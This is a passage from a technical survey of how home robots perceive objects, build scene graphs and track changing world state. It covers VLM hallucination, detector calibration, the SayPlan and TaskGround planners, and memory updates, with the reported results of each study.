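The most common error was giving the same answer for both images, such as "open cabinet" twice. But when the researchers compared the internal probabilities of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, across the two images, they could match the images to the right answers in 73.8% of cases. This means the model had detected the difference but lost it when producing its final answer. A robot might therefore recognise a state more reliably by comparing the current image with an earlier one whose state is known.

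### Objects that the model expects to see

In perceptual hallucination, a VLM reports an absent object because the room or the question makes it likely. The model bases its answer on both the image and patterns from its training, where kitchens usually contain water and people rarely ask for things that aren't there. A planner can also invent an object when its scene list is correct, but perceptual hallucination puts the false object in the list itself.

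*Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) describes how a robot that searches its stored images can wrongly conclude that an object is present. One version of their system used a language model to read captions of the images and decide whether the object was there. If the captions mention a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner, the language model may conclude that there is dish soap too. This helps when a caption omits soap that is there, but it produces a false match when there is none.

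Looking at the image doesn't remove the effect of context. When Liang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check SAM 3's results, the share of false names accepted fell from 21.2% to 13.5% overall. But in misleading settings it rose from 7.9% to 12.0%, perhaps because the VLM gave more weight to the surroundings.

Expectations also affect what VLMs report about parts of objects. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part from familiar objects and asked ten VLMs about it. The models tended to report the part as present, sometimes even when an external tool had given them evidence that it was missing. The researchers call the test a small diagnostic, so it can't establish how common the error is. If the same error occurs in kitchens, a VLM could report a cap on an open bottle or a complete rim on a chipped cup.

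### Tests with absent objects

CHAIR and POPE are common metrics for hallucinated objects, but tests on indoor and robot images are closer to the situation at the counter. Paul and colleagues used recordings of eight apartments with 100 queries for each, about 30% of them for objects that weren't there. Most versions of their system retrieved the five most promising images, then either chose one or reported that the object was absent. Wu and colleagues included questions with a false assumption, such as what the teddy bear on the bed was made of when there was no teddy bear. Yeke and colleagues' test included 1,250 instructions that named an absent object.

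| Study | System | Correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues | Best match only | 0% |
| | Language model reading captions | about 9% |
| | SAM 3 on every image | 67.6% |
| | Caption search, then SAM 3 | 92.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 13.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.7% |
| | People | 94.2% |
| Yeke and colleagues | Six VLMs together | 41.3% |

The studies' tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but in Paul and colleagues' test, a visual check clearly improved the results. Running SAM 3 on every image was less reliable than running it on five, because each extra image added another chance of a false match.

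The most cautious version found only 63.8% of the objects that were present, and it did worse with descriptions such as "backpack by the couch" than with single nouns. When a language model made the final choice using both the captions and SAM 3's scores, the system found 78.3% of the objects that were present but rejected only 77.5% of the absent ones. These figures measure the same trade-off seen in the invented kitchens, between finding objects that are present and rejecting those that are absent.

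A prompt can make a VLM decline more often. When Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy and examples to the prompt, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for robot planning, declined 93.6% of the instructions, up from 18.2%. But the correct response to every instruction in that test was to decline, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The lists of absent objects also came from a VLM, and some may have been wrong.

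Wu and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions so they could measure unnecessary refusals. A cautionary prompt raised the share of unanswerable questions that the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined from 28.6% to 75.9%. But the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, when refusing at random would give 50%. Further training seemed to work better than the prompt, but the trained model did about as well when the researchers replaced the images with random ones. It had learned which wordings usually belong to unanswerable questions, which wouldn't help a robot decide whether there is water on a particular counter.

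### What a confidence of 0.9 should mean

A recogniser is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For a detector, nine in ten of the boxes with a score of 0.9 should be correct. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The detector scores that Soon and Hsieh examined don't meet this standard. Across 56,630 detections, the scores were too low by an average of 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones. They also depend on the prompt's wording. When the researchers replaced a specific name such as "a dog" with "an object", the average score for the same objects fell from 0.40 to 0.19. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that in tests on plant images, the same object can score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15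 with another.

Soon and Hsieh partly corrected the scores with $s_{corr} = s^{1/T}$, using a separate $T$ for each object size. For small objects $T$ was 1.28, which raises a score of 0.20 to about 0.28. The average calibration error for small objects fell from 0.102 to 0.047. The correction also moved more false boxes up the ranking, and average precision, which measures how well the ranking separates right from wrong boxes, fell from 0.500 to 0.476.

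Soon and Hsieh searched for objects that were in the photographs, so the underconfidence they found doesn't show that a detector is safe. It can score present objects too low and still accept an absent one. How far to trust a match also depends on how often the object is there. Suppose a robot finds a present object 63.8% of the time and wrongly accepts an absent one 7.5% of the time, as in Paul and colleagues' most cautious version. About 95% of its matches will be right if the counter has water on seven days in ten, but only about 49% if it has water on one day in ten.

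With a calibrated probability $p$ that the bottle is water, an engineer could set the threshold from the costs of the two errors. If handing over the wrong bottle costs $H$ and failing to bring water costs $M$, the robot should act only when

$$p > \frac{H}{H + M}$$

If giving someone cleaning fluid is 99 times as bad as bringing nothing, the robot needs a probability above 0.99 that the object is water, so a calibrated 0.9 is too low. A raw detector score can't replace $p$ in this formula. For each type of object, the engineer would have to measure how often each score is right in similar kitchens, including kitchens without water. An overall average could hide serious problems, since *DASH* (2025) found that most errors by OWLv2, a widely used detector, came from a few object categories.

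## Three-dimensional maps and scene graphs given to the planner

A detector works on one image at a time, but a home robot also needs to know about rooms it can't currently see. Many systems therefore combine their images into a scene graph, a map whose nodes are objects and places and whose edges are relations such as "on" or "inside". A flat graph holds all objects at one level, while a hierarchical graph groups objects into rooms and rooms into buildings (Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues, 2026, *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments*). The planner receives some or all of the graph as text, which presents any errors it contains as facts about the home.

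### How a robot builds the graph

*ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023) combines existing models to build an open-vocabulary graph from a series of RGB-D images and the camera's pose (position and orientation) for each image.

First, the segmentation model Segment Anything outlines every region that looks like an object, without naming it. It may outline a bottle's cap separately from its body, or draw one outline around two touching bottles. The finished graphs sometimes lack small or thin objects.

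CLIP then turns each region into a vector, which the software later uses for similarity matching. The region for a clear bottle also shows the wall tiles behind it, so the vector may partly represent the wall.

Next, the software uses the depth image and the camera pose to convert the region's pixels into a cloud of points in the room. False depth readings put points in the wrong place, and an error in the pose shifts every object in that image. A clustering algorithm removes stray points, but if most of the depth readings for a bottle come from the wall behind it, the algorithm may keep the wall's points and discard the bottle's.

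The robot sees the same bottle in many images, so the software has to decide whether each new region belongs to an existing node. It compares the region with every node whose points partly overlap the region's own, using

$$\phi = \left(\frac{f_{new} \cdot f_{node}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\right) + \phi_{geo}$$

The part in brackets measures how similar the two vectors are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second part, $\phi_{geo}$, is the share of the region's points that lie within 2.5 cm of a point in the node. The software adds the region to the node with the highest score if that score is above 1.1, and otherwise creates a new node.

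This rule can produce duplicate nodes. Two identical vectors contribute only 1, so more than a tenth of the points must also overlap. In the earlier example, a false depth reading placed the water bottle 25 cm too far back. If another view has the correct depth, the two clouds don't overlap and the graph contains two water bottles.

The same rule can merge different objects. Suppose the vectors of the water bottle and the cleaning fluid have a cosine similarity of 0.9, which contributes 0.95 to the score. The software then merges the bottles if more than 15% of the points are close enough, which is likely when the bottles are almost touching. It averages their vectors and combines their points. No later step separates them, so the planner receives one identifier for both bottles.

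After the last image, the vision-language model LLaVA describes each object in up to ten views, and GPT-4 combines the descriptions into a short tag and a one-sentence caption. GPT-4 is instructed to trust an object that several descriptions mention, and to mark the node as invalid if the descriptions conflict. This corrects occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help when all the views are misleading. For example, if the label on the cleaning fluid faces the wall, LLaVA may describe it as a water bottle in all ten views.

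The tag can also omit uncertainty that is in the caption. One node in a test room had the tag "vase" and the caption "a white, floral-patterned vase (or possibly a ceramic bowl)". A planner that used only the tag would miss the possibility that the object was a bowl.

To find relations, the software measures how much the objects' three-dimensional boxes overlap. It then keeps just enough edges to connect the objects, forming what is called a minimum spanning tree. For 50 objects, this leaves at most 49 edges out of 1,225 possible pairs. The graph could record that the water is on the counter but omit that the cleaning fluid stands in front of the water.

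GPT-4 labels each remaining edge from the two objects' captions and positions, without an image, so it can produce false relations. The box around a cabinet with an open door includes the empty space in front of it, so GPT-4 might label a bottle standing there as "inside" the cabinet. It can also label an edge with a possibility, such as that a backpack "may be stored in" a closet. If the planner treats this as the backpack's location, it sends the robot to the closet even if the backpack is elsewhere.

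Finally, the software writes the graph as text. An entry for the bottle might look like this (the values are invented):

```
id: 14
bbox_extent: [0.07, 0.07, 0.25]
bbox_center: [0.21, 0.60, 0.95]
object_tag: water bottle
caption: a clear plastic bottle of water
```

Gu and colleagues gave their planner only these five fields. None of them records whether the cap is on or how reliable the label is. They even omit the relations from the previous step, so the planner has to infer from the coordinates what is on the counter.

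Robots often estimate uncertainty, but they usually keep it outside the scene graph. Giberna and colleagues describe factor graphs, which estimate positions by weighting each measurement by its reliability. In the most common design, the robot builds its scene graph from the resulting positions. Carrying the uncertainty of learned recognition into the scene graph remains an open problem.

### How accurate the graph is

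Gu and colleagues asked people to judge graphs of seven rooms from Replica, a dataset of digitally reconstructed interiors. A label counted as correct if at least two of three raters agreed that it was. On average, 71% of the labels and 88% of the relations were correct. The graphs contained 315 recognisable objects and 21 duplicates.

A planner often needs several of these facts at once. For "the water bottle is on the counter", it needs two correct labels and one correct relation. If the errors were independent, all three would be right about 44% of the time (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.88). That figure is probably too low for this example, because a counter is large and easy to recognise. But the raters judged only what was in the graph, so missing objects and relations didn't lower the scores. Most of the wrong labels came from LLaVA, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

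Wrong labels can also affect how the robot moves. In another test, a wheeled robot had to leave an area surrounded by objects, and a language model used the captions to decide which ones the robot could push or drive through. The robot drove through a curtain, pushed a basketball aside, and avoided bricks and an iron dumbbell. If the caption had called the dumbbell a toy, the robot might have driven into it.

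### Fitting a building into a prompt

Agia, Jatavallabhula and colleagues found in *TASKOGRAPHY* that scene graphs typically contain hundreds of objects and symbols, which makes planning over the whole graph impractical. Rana, Haviland and colleagues address this in *SayPlan* (2023) with a four-level graph: floors, rooms, fixed items such as counters, and movable objects such as bottles.

The language model starts with a collapsed graph showing only the top level. It can expand a node to reveal the level below, or contract it again if nothing there seems relevant. A list of the nodes it has already expanded keeps it from searching the same place twice. To find the water, it might expand the ground floor, then the kitchen, then the counter. It then plans with only the visible part of the graph, and an ordinary route-finding algorithm fills in the path between rooms.

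Collapsing the graph reduced the initial description from 6,731 to 878 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) for an office floor, and from 6,598 to 1,817 for a three-storey house. In each building, GPT-4 found a suitable part of the graph in 86.7% of simple searches and 73.3% of complex ones, while people succeeded every time.

The search depends on familiar places and informative names. GPT-4 looked for a ripe banana in the kitchen and then the cafeteria. It would probably find water in the kitchen just as easily, but it might miss a bottle that someone keeps in the garage. If the home has a second counter in the utility room and that room's branch of the graph stays collapsed, the planner also can't tell that it needs to ask which counter the person means.

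Collapsed branches are a particular problem when the answer depends on something being absent. GPT-4 consistently failed on requests such as "Find me a bathroom with no toilet". Under the closed-world assumption, a planner could conclude that there is no water because it hasn't expanded the node that contains the water. It would be safer to report an object as absent only after expanding every node that could contain it.

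*UniPlan* (2026) describes a modified version of SayPlan in which expanding a room reveals the descriptions of all the objects in it. This takes fewer search steps but produces more text per room.

In *Context Matters! Relaxing Goals with LLMs for Feasible 3D Scene Planning*, Musumeci, Brienza and colleagues (2025) got a much less favourable result for SayPlan. They wrote their own implementation because no official code was available, and it produced a successful plan for 46% of tasks. A language model given the goal and the graph in a single prompt succeeded on 71.2%. This suggests that a graph short enough to fit in the prompt may not need a search, although the two methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of collapsing the graph.

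### When the list is long

Current models accept much longer prompts than 2023 models did, but they can still use a long list badly. *TASKGROUND* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 household tasks in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The baseline gave a model the complete scene graph and asked for a list of actions. In VirtualHome, this took about 84,300 tokens per task.

TaskGround first gives the model a short inventory of objects and asks which ones matter. Ordinary code then looks up those objects in the graph, discards any name that matches nothing, and restores the relations between the rest. The model then lists the conditions to achieve, and a rule-based program turns them into actions. The two prompts together use about 4,700 tokens in VirtualHome.

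The table gives success rates on tasks that required only the right final state.

| Model | VirtualHome, whole graph | VirtualHome, TaskGround | BEHAVIOR, whole graph | BEHAVIOR, TaskGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.5% | 73.5% | 46.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% | 63.0% | 27.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 49.0% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 43.1% |

GPT-4o's plan for bringing bread to an office couch used identifiers that weren't in the graph. It wrote `bread_id` and `dining_area_id` where the simulator expected numbers such as 3000. Li, Feng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing among hundreds of valid identifiers, but they don't test that explanation separately or report how often the error occurs. On a robot, such a placeholder would probably be harmless, because software can reject an identifier that isn't in the graph.

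Shortening the list accounts for only part of the improvement. When Qwen3.5-9B received the selected objects but still had to write the actions itself, the share of required conditions it recovered rose from 18.0% to 43.8% on tasks that specified only a final state, but fell from 21.3% to 15.8% on tasks that also specified an order. The full method reached 79.3% and 52.5%, respectively. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having the model list goals while ordinary code handles steps such as opening a freezer before taking out the bread.

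Selection can also leave out something important. Replacing TaskGround's selection with the objects each task required improved performance further. As with LENS, the selection could omit the cleaning fluid that the robot needs to avoid.

### Planning with errors in the graph

The TaskGround tests used graphs taken directly from simulators, so they contained none of the errors that cameras introduce. *SCOPE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on faulty graphs. A language model wrote 100 graphs with logical mistakes and missing attributes, along with 300 instructions. For example, a graph might contain a cabinet without recording that it can open.

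Several of the methods use PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems with predicates, preconditions and effects. In LLM+P, a language model translates the instruction into PDDL and a conventional planner solves the resulting problem. DELTA does the same after dividing the task into smaller goals. LLMGenPlan uses a language model to write a program that generates the plan. In the simplest baseline, a language model writes the whole plan at once.

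SCOPE also divides the task and uses a conventional planner, but it treats a failure as a sign that the graph is incomplete:

1. The planner reports that it can't solve part of the task.
2. The software identifies the action that part required, such as switching on a lamp.
3. It compares the action's preconditions with the graph and finds what is missing, such as the attribute "powerable". A table of rules covers common cases, and a language model handles the others.
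4. It adds the missing fact to the graph and runs the planner again.

In symbols, if $\sigma$ is the set of missing facts, the repair is $SG_{new} = SG_{old} \cup \sigma$.

| Method | Executable | Task fully achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| LLMGenPlan with replanning | 61.3% | 23.0% |
| LLM+P | 48.0% | 41.7% |
| DELTA | 67.0% | 46.3% |
| SCOPE | 92.7% | 70.7% |

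The second column measures whether the actions could run in the simulated world. The third counts only the plans that a language model graded 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The large difference between the two columns for LLMGenPlan shows that a plan can run without achieving what the person asked for.

SCOPE's repair suits its purpose of producing training examples for planning models, because the scene is invented and adding a fact to the graph also changes the scene. In a real kitchen, the repair would change only the graph, so the added fact could be false. If a plan fails because the graph lacks `contains(bottle_1, water)`, the repair would add that statement even if the bottle contains cleaning fluid.

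A robot could still use the first three steps. The missing precondition is the fact it needs to find out, so it could look at the bottle or ask the person. It would add the fact to the graph only if what it learned supported it.

The comparison favours SCOPE because none of the baselines could correct the graph. The test also doesn't cover duplicates, merged bottles or false positions, since a language model wrote the graphs. These errors can be more dangerous than missing attributes. A conventional planner finds no plan when a required fact is missing, so the robot stays where it is. But if the graph labels cleaning fluid as water, no required fact is missing, and the planner produces a valid plan to deliver the cleaning fluid.

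Checks against the graph have the same limitation. SayPlan simulates each plan on the graph and returns messages such as "cannot pick up banana" if the fridge is closed. On long tasks, this raised the share of executable plans from 13.3% for a language model alone to 86.6%. With at most five rounds of replanning, 6.67% of tasks still involved invented nodes. Rana and colleagues assume that the graph is already built and that objects stay where they were.

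Musumeci and colleagues similarly reject any plan that uses an object missing from the scene graph. In their tests, DELTA found a plan for 65.8% of tasks, but only 39.3% of tasks had a plan that also passed this check.

### Text or images

The main alternative to an explicit graph is to give the planner the images and have it identify what is in them. The graph has practical advantages because an engineer can read it and find the wrong label, ordinary code can check a plan against it, and it covers rooms outside the current view. The planner described earlier that kept reaching for a bowl in a closed cabinet worked from the current image, without a graph.

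The disadvantage is that the graph fixes each object's label before anyone knows the task. A caption such as "clear plastic bottle" may be good enough for tidying the kitchen but not for choosing something to drink. Once the software has replaced the image with text, the planner can't check it for a hazard symbol.

Gu and colleagues compared two ways of searching their graphs. One compared the query with the stored image vectors, and the other had a language model read the captions. Their results for the Replica rooms show both sides of this trade-off.

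| Query | Method | Correct first choice | Correct in first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct description | Image vectors | 59% | 86% |
| | Captions | 61% | 64% |
| Negation, such as a drink "other than soda" | Image vectors | 26% | 71% |
| | Captions | 80% | 97% |

For direct descriptions, the captions and the image vectors gave about equally good first choices, but the second and third choices helped much more with the image vectors. This is probably because the language model can't recognize an object from a wrong caption, while the object's image vector still resembles the query. For negation, the captions worked far better because the language model could reason about the words. The test used only five negation queries for each type of room, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

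A planner that works from images still has to identify the bottle. Vision-language models also make recognition errors, so such a planner could make the same mistake that appears in the graph and, like a VLA, leave less evidence of it.

Combining a scene graph with images seems more promising for a home robot. The map in *UniPlan* stores images at the nodes for fixed items, so a system can use the graph to find the counter and the image to see what is on it. The image would have to be recent, since someone may have moved objects after the robot took it.

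The text in each node can also be more cautious. A node could have the label "clear bottle, contents unknown" instead of "water bottle", and a link to the best images.

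## World state that is out of date

Even a perfect scene graph describes the home as it was when the robot last looked. If someone carries the water bottle from the counter to the dining table, `on(water_bottle, counter)` becomes false, although no camera or detector has made a mistake. Unless the software also stores when the robot last saw each object, the planner receives stale records in the same form as current ones.

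### How a correct record becomes false

People are the most obvious cause of an out-of-date world state. They carry bottles to other rooms, empty them and put other things in their place. If someone has taken the water away, the gripper has nothing to hold. If they have also left cleaning fluid in the same spot, the outdated record leads the arm to the wrong bottle.

The robot's own actions can also make its record of the world false, as when the software records a grasp without confirming it. Even a confirmed grasp can become out of date if the object then falls. *ADM-Planner* (Xiao, Ji and Feroskhan, 2026) describes a robot that collects cans for recycling. The robot marks a can as grasped only after verifying the grasp, and later camera observations can't reverse that status. This prevents a false sighting from erasing a correct record of the grasp. But if the can falls on the way to the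 bin, the record probably stays wrong until a later action fails.

An object can also change condition without moving, as when someone takes the cap off the bottle. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can carry out every washing motion successfully without establishing that the cup is clean. An object's recorded condition therefore needs its own test, separate from checking that the object is still there.

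The robot's estimate of its own position can drift even when nothing in the kitchen has changed. The robot calculates its position partly by adding up its measured movements, so small errors accumulate. A heading error of 3° shifts the estimated position of a bottle 2 m away by about 10 cm, which is more than the bottle's width. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before, mapping software can correct the estimated path, but the positions of objects recorded along the way still depend on the uncorrected path.

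*DREAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by keeping a history of images. If a correction changes the estimated camera position for an important image by more than 10 cm, or the camera angle by more than 5°, the software marks that image as inconsistent. If more than two thirds of the important images are marked, it rebuilds the whole map. If fewer are marked, it may rebuild only the recent part. Corrections below the limits have no effect, so a heading error of almost 5° could leave an object 2 m away misplaced by up to 17 cm.

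Finally, the scene can change while the software is still computing. The home robot in *OmniNav* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes 0.30 seconds to add a camera frame to its map, another 4.58 seconds to confirm that an object fits a detailed description, and 2.85 seconds to choose where to stand. If someone slides the bottle along the counter at 20 cm per second, it moves 6 cm during the map update. In the seven seconds after that, they could carry it out of the room.

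### How long to trust a record

A simple model assumes that people move an object at random times but at a constant average rate. If they move the water bottle once every two hours on average, the chance that it is still in place $t$ hours after the last sighting is

$$P(\text{in place}) = e^{-t/2}$$

After 30 minutes this is $e^{-0.25}$, or about 0.78. After two hours it is 0.37.

Now suppose the robot looks at the counter after 30 minutes and its detector finds no water bottle. The detector finds a present bottle 90% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. The failed look could mean that the bottle has gone, or that the detector missed it. Bayes' rule weighs the two:

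$$P(\text{in place} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{0.78 \times 0.1}{0.78 \times 0.1 + 0.22 \times 1} \approx 0.26$$

So there is still about one chance in four that the bottle is where the record has it. The appropriate action changes with the probability:

| Evidence | Chance the bottle is in place | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Seen 30 minutes ago | 0.78 | Go to the counter, but look before reaching |
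| One failed look | 0.26 | Look again from another side, and keep the record for now |
| Two failed looks | 0.03 | Search elsewhere, or tell the person it can't find the water |

The last value assumes that the two looks are independent. A second image from the same position, with the same glare on the glass, would probably fail for the same reason as the first and add little evidence, so the robot should move before it looks again.

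Detecting the water raises the probability that it is still there to 1, but only because the model excludes false detections. Suppose the detector mistakes the cleaning fluid for water in 20% of the cases where the water has gone. A detection then raises the probability to only 0.94. That is below the threshold in the earlier example, where the robot needed more than 0.99 because handing over the wrong bottle was 99 times as bad as bringing nothing.

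The constant rate is also unrealistic. People move a water bottle more often at dinner than at three in the morning, and they move bottles more often than sofas. A designer could give each type of object its own rate and adjust it using the robot's log of past changes.

Tang and colleagues apply the same rule to whole regions of a home. If the robot has thoroughly searched a share $\eta$ of a region without finding the target, the probability that the target is there becomes

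$$P_{new} = \frac{(1-\eta)\,P}{(1-\eta)\,P + (1-P)}$$

With $\eta = 0.9$ and $P = 0.78$, this update gives the calculation above. In simulated searches for household objects, the robot found its target 47.3% of the time with the update. Without it, the robot succeeded 41.2% of the time because it kept returning to likely places it had already searched.

### Removing objects that have gone

DynaMem, a robot memory system from 2024, stores the scene as small cubes of space called voxels, each with a position, a time and an image embedding. Yan and colleagues follow the same general design. For each new depth image, their software calculates how far every stored voxel should be from the camera. If the camera now detects a surface behind the voxel, the space in front of that surface must be empty, so the software deletes the voxel. For example, if a stored bottle should be 1.2 m away but the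 camera measures 1.6 m in that direction, the software removes the bottle. If the camera measures 0.9 m, something is in front of the bottle's stored position, so the software keeps the record. The rule ignores anything more than 3 m away, where depth readings are noisier, so viewing a counter from the far end of a large kitchen won't delete the objects stored there.

In four laboratory scenes where people moved objects, DREAM completed 55% to 70% of long tasks on a real robot, compared with 40% to 60% for DynaMem. The two systems also differ in how they estimate the robot's position and verify a target, so the comparison doesn't show how much the memory contributed.

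The deletion rule can fail on clear bottles. As described earlier, a depth camera often measures the wall behind the glass, so the software would treat the space as empty and could delete the record of a water bottle that is still on the counter.

Tang and colleagues make deletion more gradual. Their software stores a set of points on each object's surface and compares them with each new depth image. A point counts as support if the measured distance matches the expected one, as empty if the camera sees past it, and as occluded if something nearer blocks the view. The software keeps a probability $b$ that the object is still in place and updates it with

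$$b_{new} = \frac{L_1\,\hat{b}}{L_1\,\hat{b} + L_0\,(1-\hat{b})}, \qquad \hat{b} = (1-\epsilon)\,b$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the small probability that the object has moved since the last check, and $L_1$ and $L_0$ are the probabilities of the observed mix of points if the object is in place and if it isn't. Occluded points are equally likely in both cases, so a cereal box in front of the bottle isn't evidence that the bottle is gone. The software deletes the object once $b$ falls below a threshold. This makes a few bad readings less likely to remove a transparent bottle, but readings that consistently come from the wall behind it would still remove it.

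The opposite error can also occur if someone replaces the bottle of water with a bottle of cleaning fluid of the same size. The distances still match, so the new bottle passes the depth test as if it were the old one. Detecting the swap depends on recognition, which may not distinguish the two liquids.

Tang and colleagues tested the method by having a robot visit three objects in turn in a corridor, a laboratory and a home office. They moved one of the objects during the task, and the robot found it in 8 of 9 trials. In simulation, a version without memory updates often went to the old location and stopped there.

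They also tested fetching and placing objects against a version of OK-Robot they had adapted to the same hardware, with 20 trials per condition. OK-Robot scans the scene once and then carries out its plan without correcting it.

| Condition | Adapted OK-Robot | OmniNav |
|---|---|---|
| Target out of sight at the start | 55% | 75% |
| Same, with unannounced changes during the task | 25% | 55% |

OmniNav leads by 30 percentage points under disturbance, but it already led by 20 when nothing changed. It also chooses a better place to stand and retries failed grasps, so only part of its lead can come from handling changes.

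### Keeping track of what changed

Rebuilding a whole scene graph after every change would be slow. Bao, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *PBD-AG* that DovSG, a 2025 system, avoids this by building a graph from an initial scan and then updating only the affected parts while the robot works. Their own system divides the scene by how quickly it changes. The robot explores to build a stable base graph of counters, shelves and other fixtures. Smaller objects are linked to these fixtures in the graph, and the software logs each change to an object as an event, such as "add", "move", "remove" or a transfer to another surface.

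If the robot goes to the wrong place, an engineer can check the log to see when the software last recorded a move of `bottle_1` and which camera frame that record was based on. The system also keeps removed objects in memory, so the bottle can regain its old identifier when it turns up on the dining table. In OmniNav, by contrast, a deleted object that reappears elsewhere becomes a new entry, so information attached to the old entry, such as who filled the bottle, could be lost.

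A failed detection counts against an object only if the robot should have been able to see it. PBD-AG's software projects points from the object's stored box into the image and requires at least two to be in range, inside the frame and not hidden behind something nearer. Each miss that passes this test subtracts 0.7 from the logarithm of the odds that the object exists, which roughly halves the odds. This is a much smaller reduction than in the worked example, where a miss by the 90% detector justified cutting the odds to a tenth. A bottle whose probability of existing starts at 0.78 needs five visible misses before it falls below 0.12, the threshold for removal.

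Bao and colleagues tested this on three simulated sequences in a hotel suite, each with an appearance, a disappearance, a short move and a transfer to another surface. PBD-AG caught 11 of the 12 changes, and an update rule modelled on DynaMem's caught 8. Without the visibility test, PBD-AG caught 6, and the rate at which it wrongly listed present objects as absent rose from 1.4% to 26.2%. However, simpler methods that accepted every observation scored higher on whether the record listed the objects present at each moment (0.94 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect), because PBD-AG waits for confirmation before it adds an object. The tests on physical robots were demonstrations without measured success rates.

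### Updating the plan as well as the map

*LookPlanGraph* (Onishchenko, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) assumes that the recorded positions of movable objects may be wrong. The robot receives a scene graph from an earlier visit, and the software marks every movable object in it as "unseen". The language model then chooses one action at a time. To find water, it might first go to the kitchen and then run `discover_objects(counter)`. A VLM examines the camera image and lists what is on the counter, with states such as open or closed. The software replaces the unseen entries for the counter with this list, so the language model can also use objects that weren't in the original graph. If the water isn't there, the language model can inspect the dining table next.

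This makes the old record a suggestion about where to look first. It also detects some changes in an object's condition, which the depth tests miss. But the VLM's prompt lists the objects that the robot previously saw there, with a warning that someone may have removed them. VLMs tend to report objects that the context suggests, so even with the warning, the prompt could lead the model to report a bottle that is no longer there. The software also updates the graph once an action passes a feasibility check in simulation. If the real grasp then fails, the graph is wrong until the robot looks again.

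Onishchenko and colleagues report that the method outperformed planners with fixed graphs in two simulators when objects had moved. They also assembled 514 household tasks with starting and final scene graphs, so other researchers can test planners without a physics simulator.

Planning again after every observation would be slow, and most changes in a home don't affect the current task. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare each change with the facts that the remaining plan uses. If $C$ is the set of changed facts and $D$ the set that the plan's remaining actions depend on, the robot replans only when $C \cap D \neq \emptyset$. The robot continues to the counter if a mug moves in the bedroom, but replans if the water bottle moves. The rule depends on how completely the preconditions describe the task. If someone puts a bottle of cleaning fluid next to the water, the facts about the water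 bottle may stay the same, so the robot may not replan even though it could now confuse the two bottles.

Their system must also handle reports that arrive late, since a flying robot spots some of the cans. The system weakens the support for each old position over time and adds new support according to the source's reliability. An observation by the ground robot's own sensors overrides both. In a simple grid simulation, with 100 runs per scenario, they compared this memory with other kinds. Nothing moved in the smallest scenario, and larger ones had more movement, more false reports and longer delays.

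| Memory | 6 containers | 10 containers | 14 containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 17% | 11% |
| Initial scene only | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Every observation | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| ADM-Planner | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The initial scene was sufficient until objects moved. After that, updating the record accounted for most of the difference, and Xiao and colleagues call the remaining three-point gap inconclusive. Selecting what to show the planner mainly reduced the estimated amount of text, by about 96%. The test used a fixed rule instead of a language model to make decisions, so the results concern the memory more than the planning.

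### When another look is worth the time

None of these methods can detect a change that the robot hasn't observed. If someone moves a water bottle from the counter to the dining table, the robot's memory still places it on the counter until the camera points there again. If the robot sees the bottle on the table first, the record may contain two bottles until the robot returns to the counter.

The methods also differ in how they treat an object between observations. OmniNav leaves the object's probability unchanged until the next check, so a bottle last seen a week ago can have the same probability as one seen a minute ago. ADM-Planner reduces its support for a position as time passes, which is closer to the persistence model.

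A robot can use that model to decide whether to check. Suppose a look from the kitchen door takes 5 seconds and a wasted trip to the counter takes 60. If the look settles the question, it saves time on average when

$$(1 - p) \times 60 > 5$$

where $p$ is the chance that the bottle is still in place. This holds when $p$ is below about 0.92, which a bottle that people move every two hours reaches after ten minutes. For a sofa that they move once a year, it would take a month. If a stale record could cause a collision or put the wrong liquid in someone's hand, the cost of being wrong is far higher than 60 seconds, and the robot should check even a very recent record.

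*Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to collisions. The robot drives through rooms where objects stay still for a while but may move between visits. It has one camera on its base and another on its arm, which it can point around corners while it drives.

For each object, the software stores the probability that it is unchanged and a measure of how uncertain that probability is. If the robot hasn't seen an object for a long time, the software adds artificial evidence of change, so the uncertainty grows. Empty space becomes uncertain in the same way, since someone may have put something there. When the robot sees that one edge of a cabinet has shifted, the uncertainty grows for the whole cabinet, including the hidden parts.

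The robot then compares up to ten directions and distances for the arm camera. For each, it estimates how much the view would reduce the uncertainty, giving more weight to places the robot is likely to pass through. The controller moves the camera only in ways that let the base follow its path just as closely.

The robot completed all nine loops without a collision, three in each of three cluttered rooms. A version that pointed the camera at the path ahead completed six. Versions that used a fixed camera, random views or uncertainty alone completed three each. Uncertainty alone did no better than a fixed camera because the robot often looked towards unexplored areas that didn't affect its next turn.

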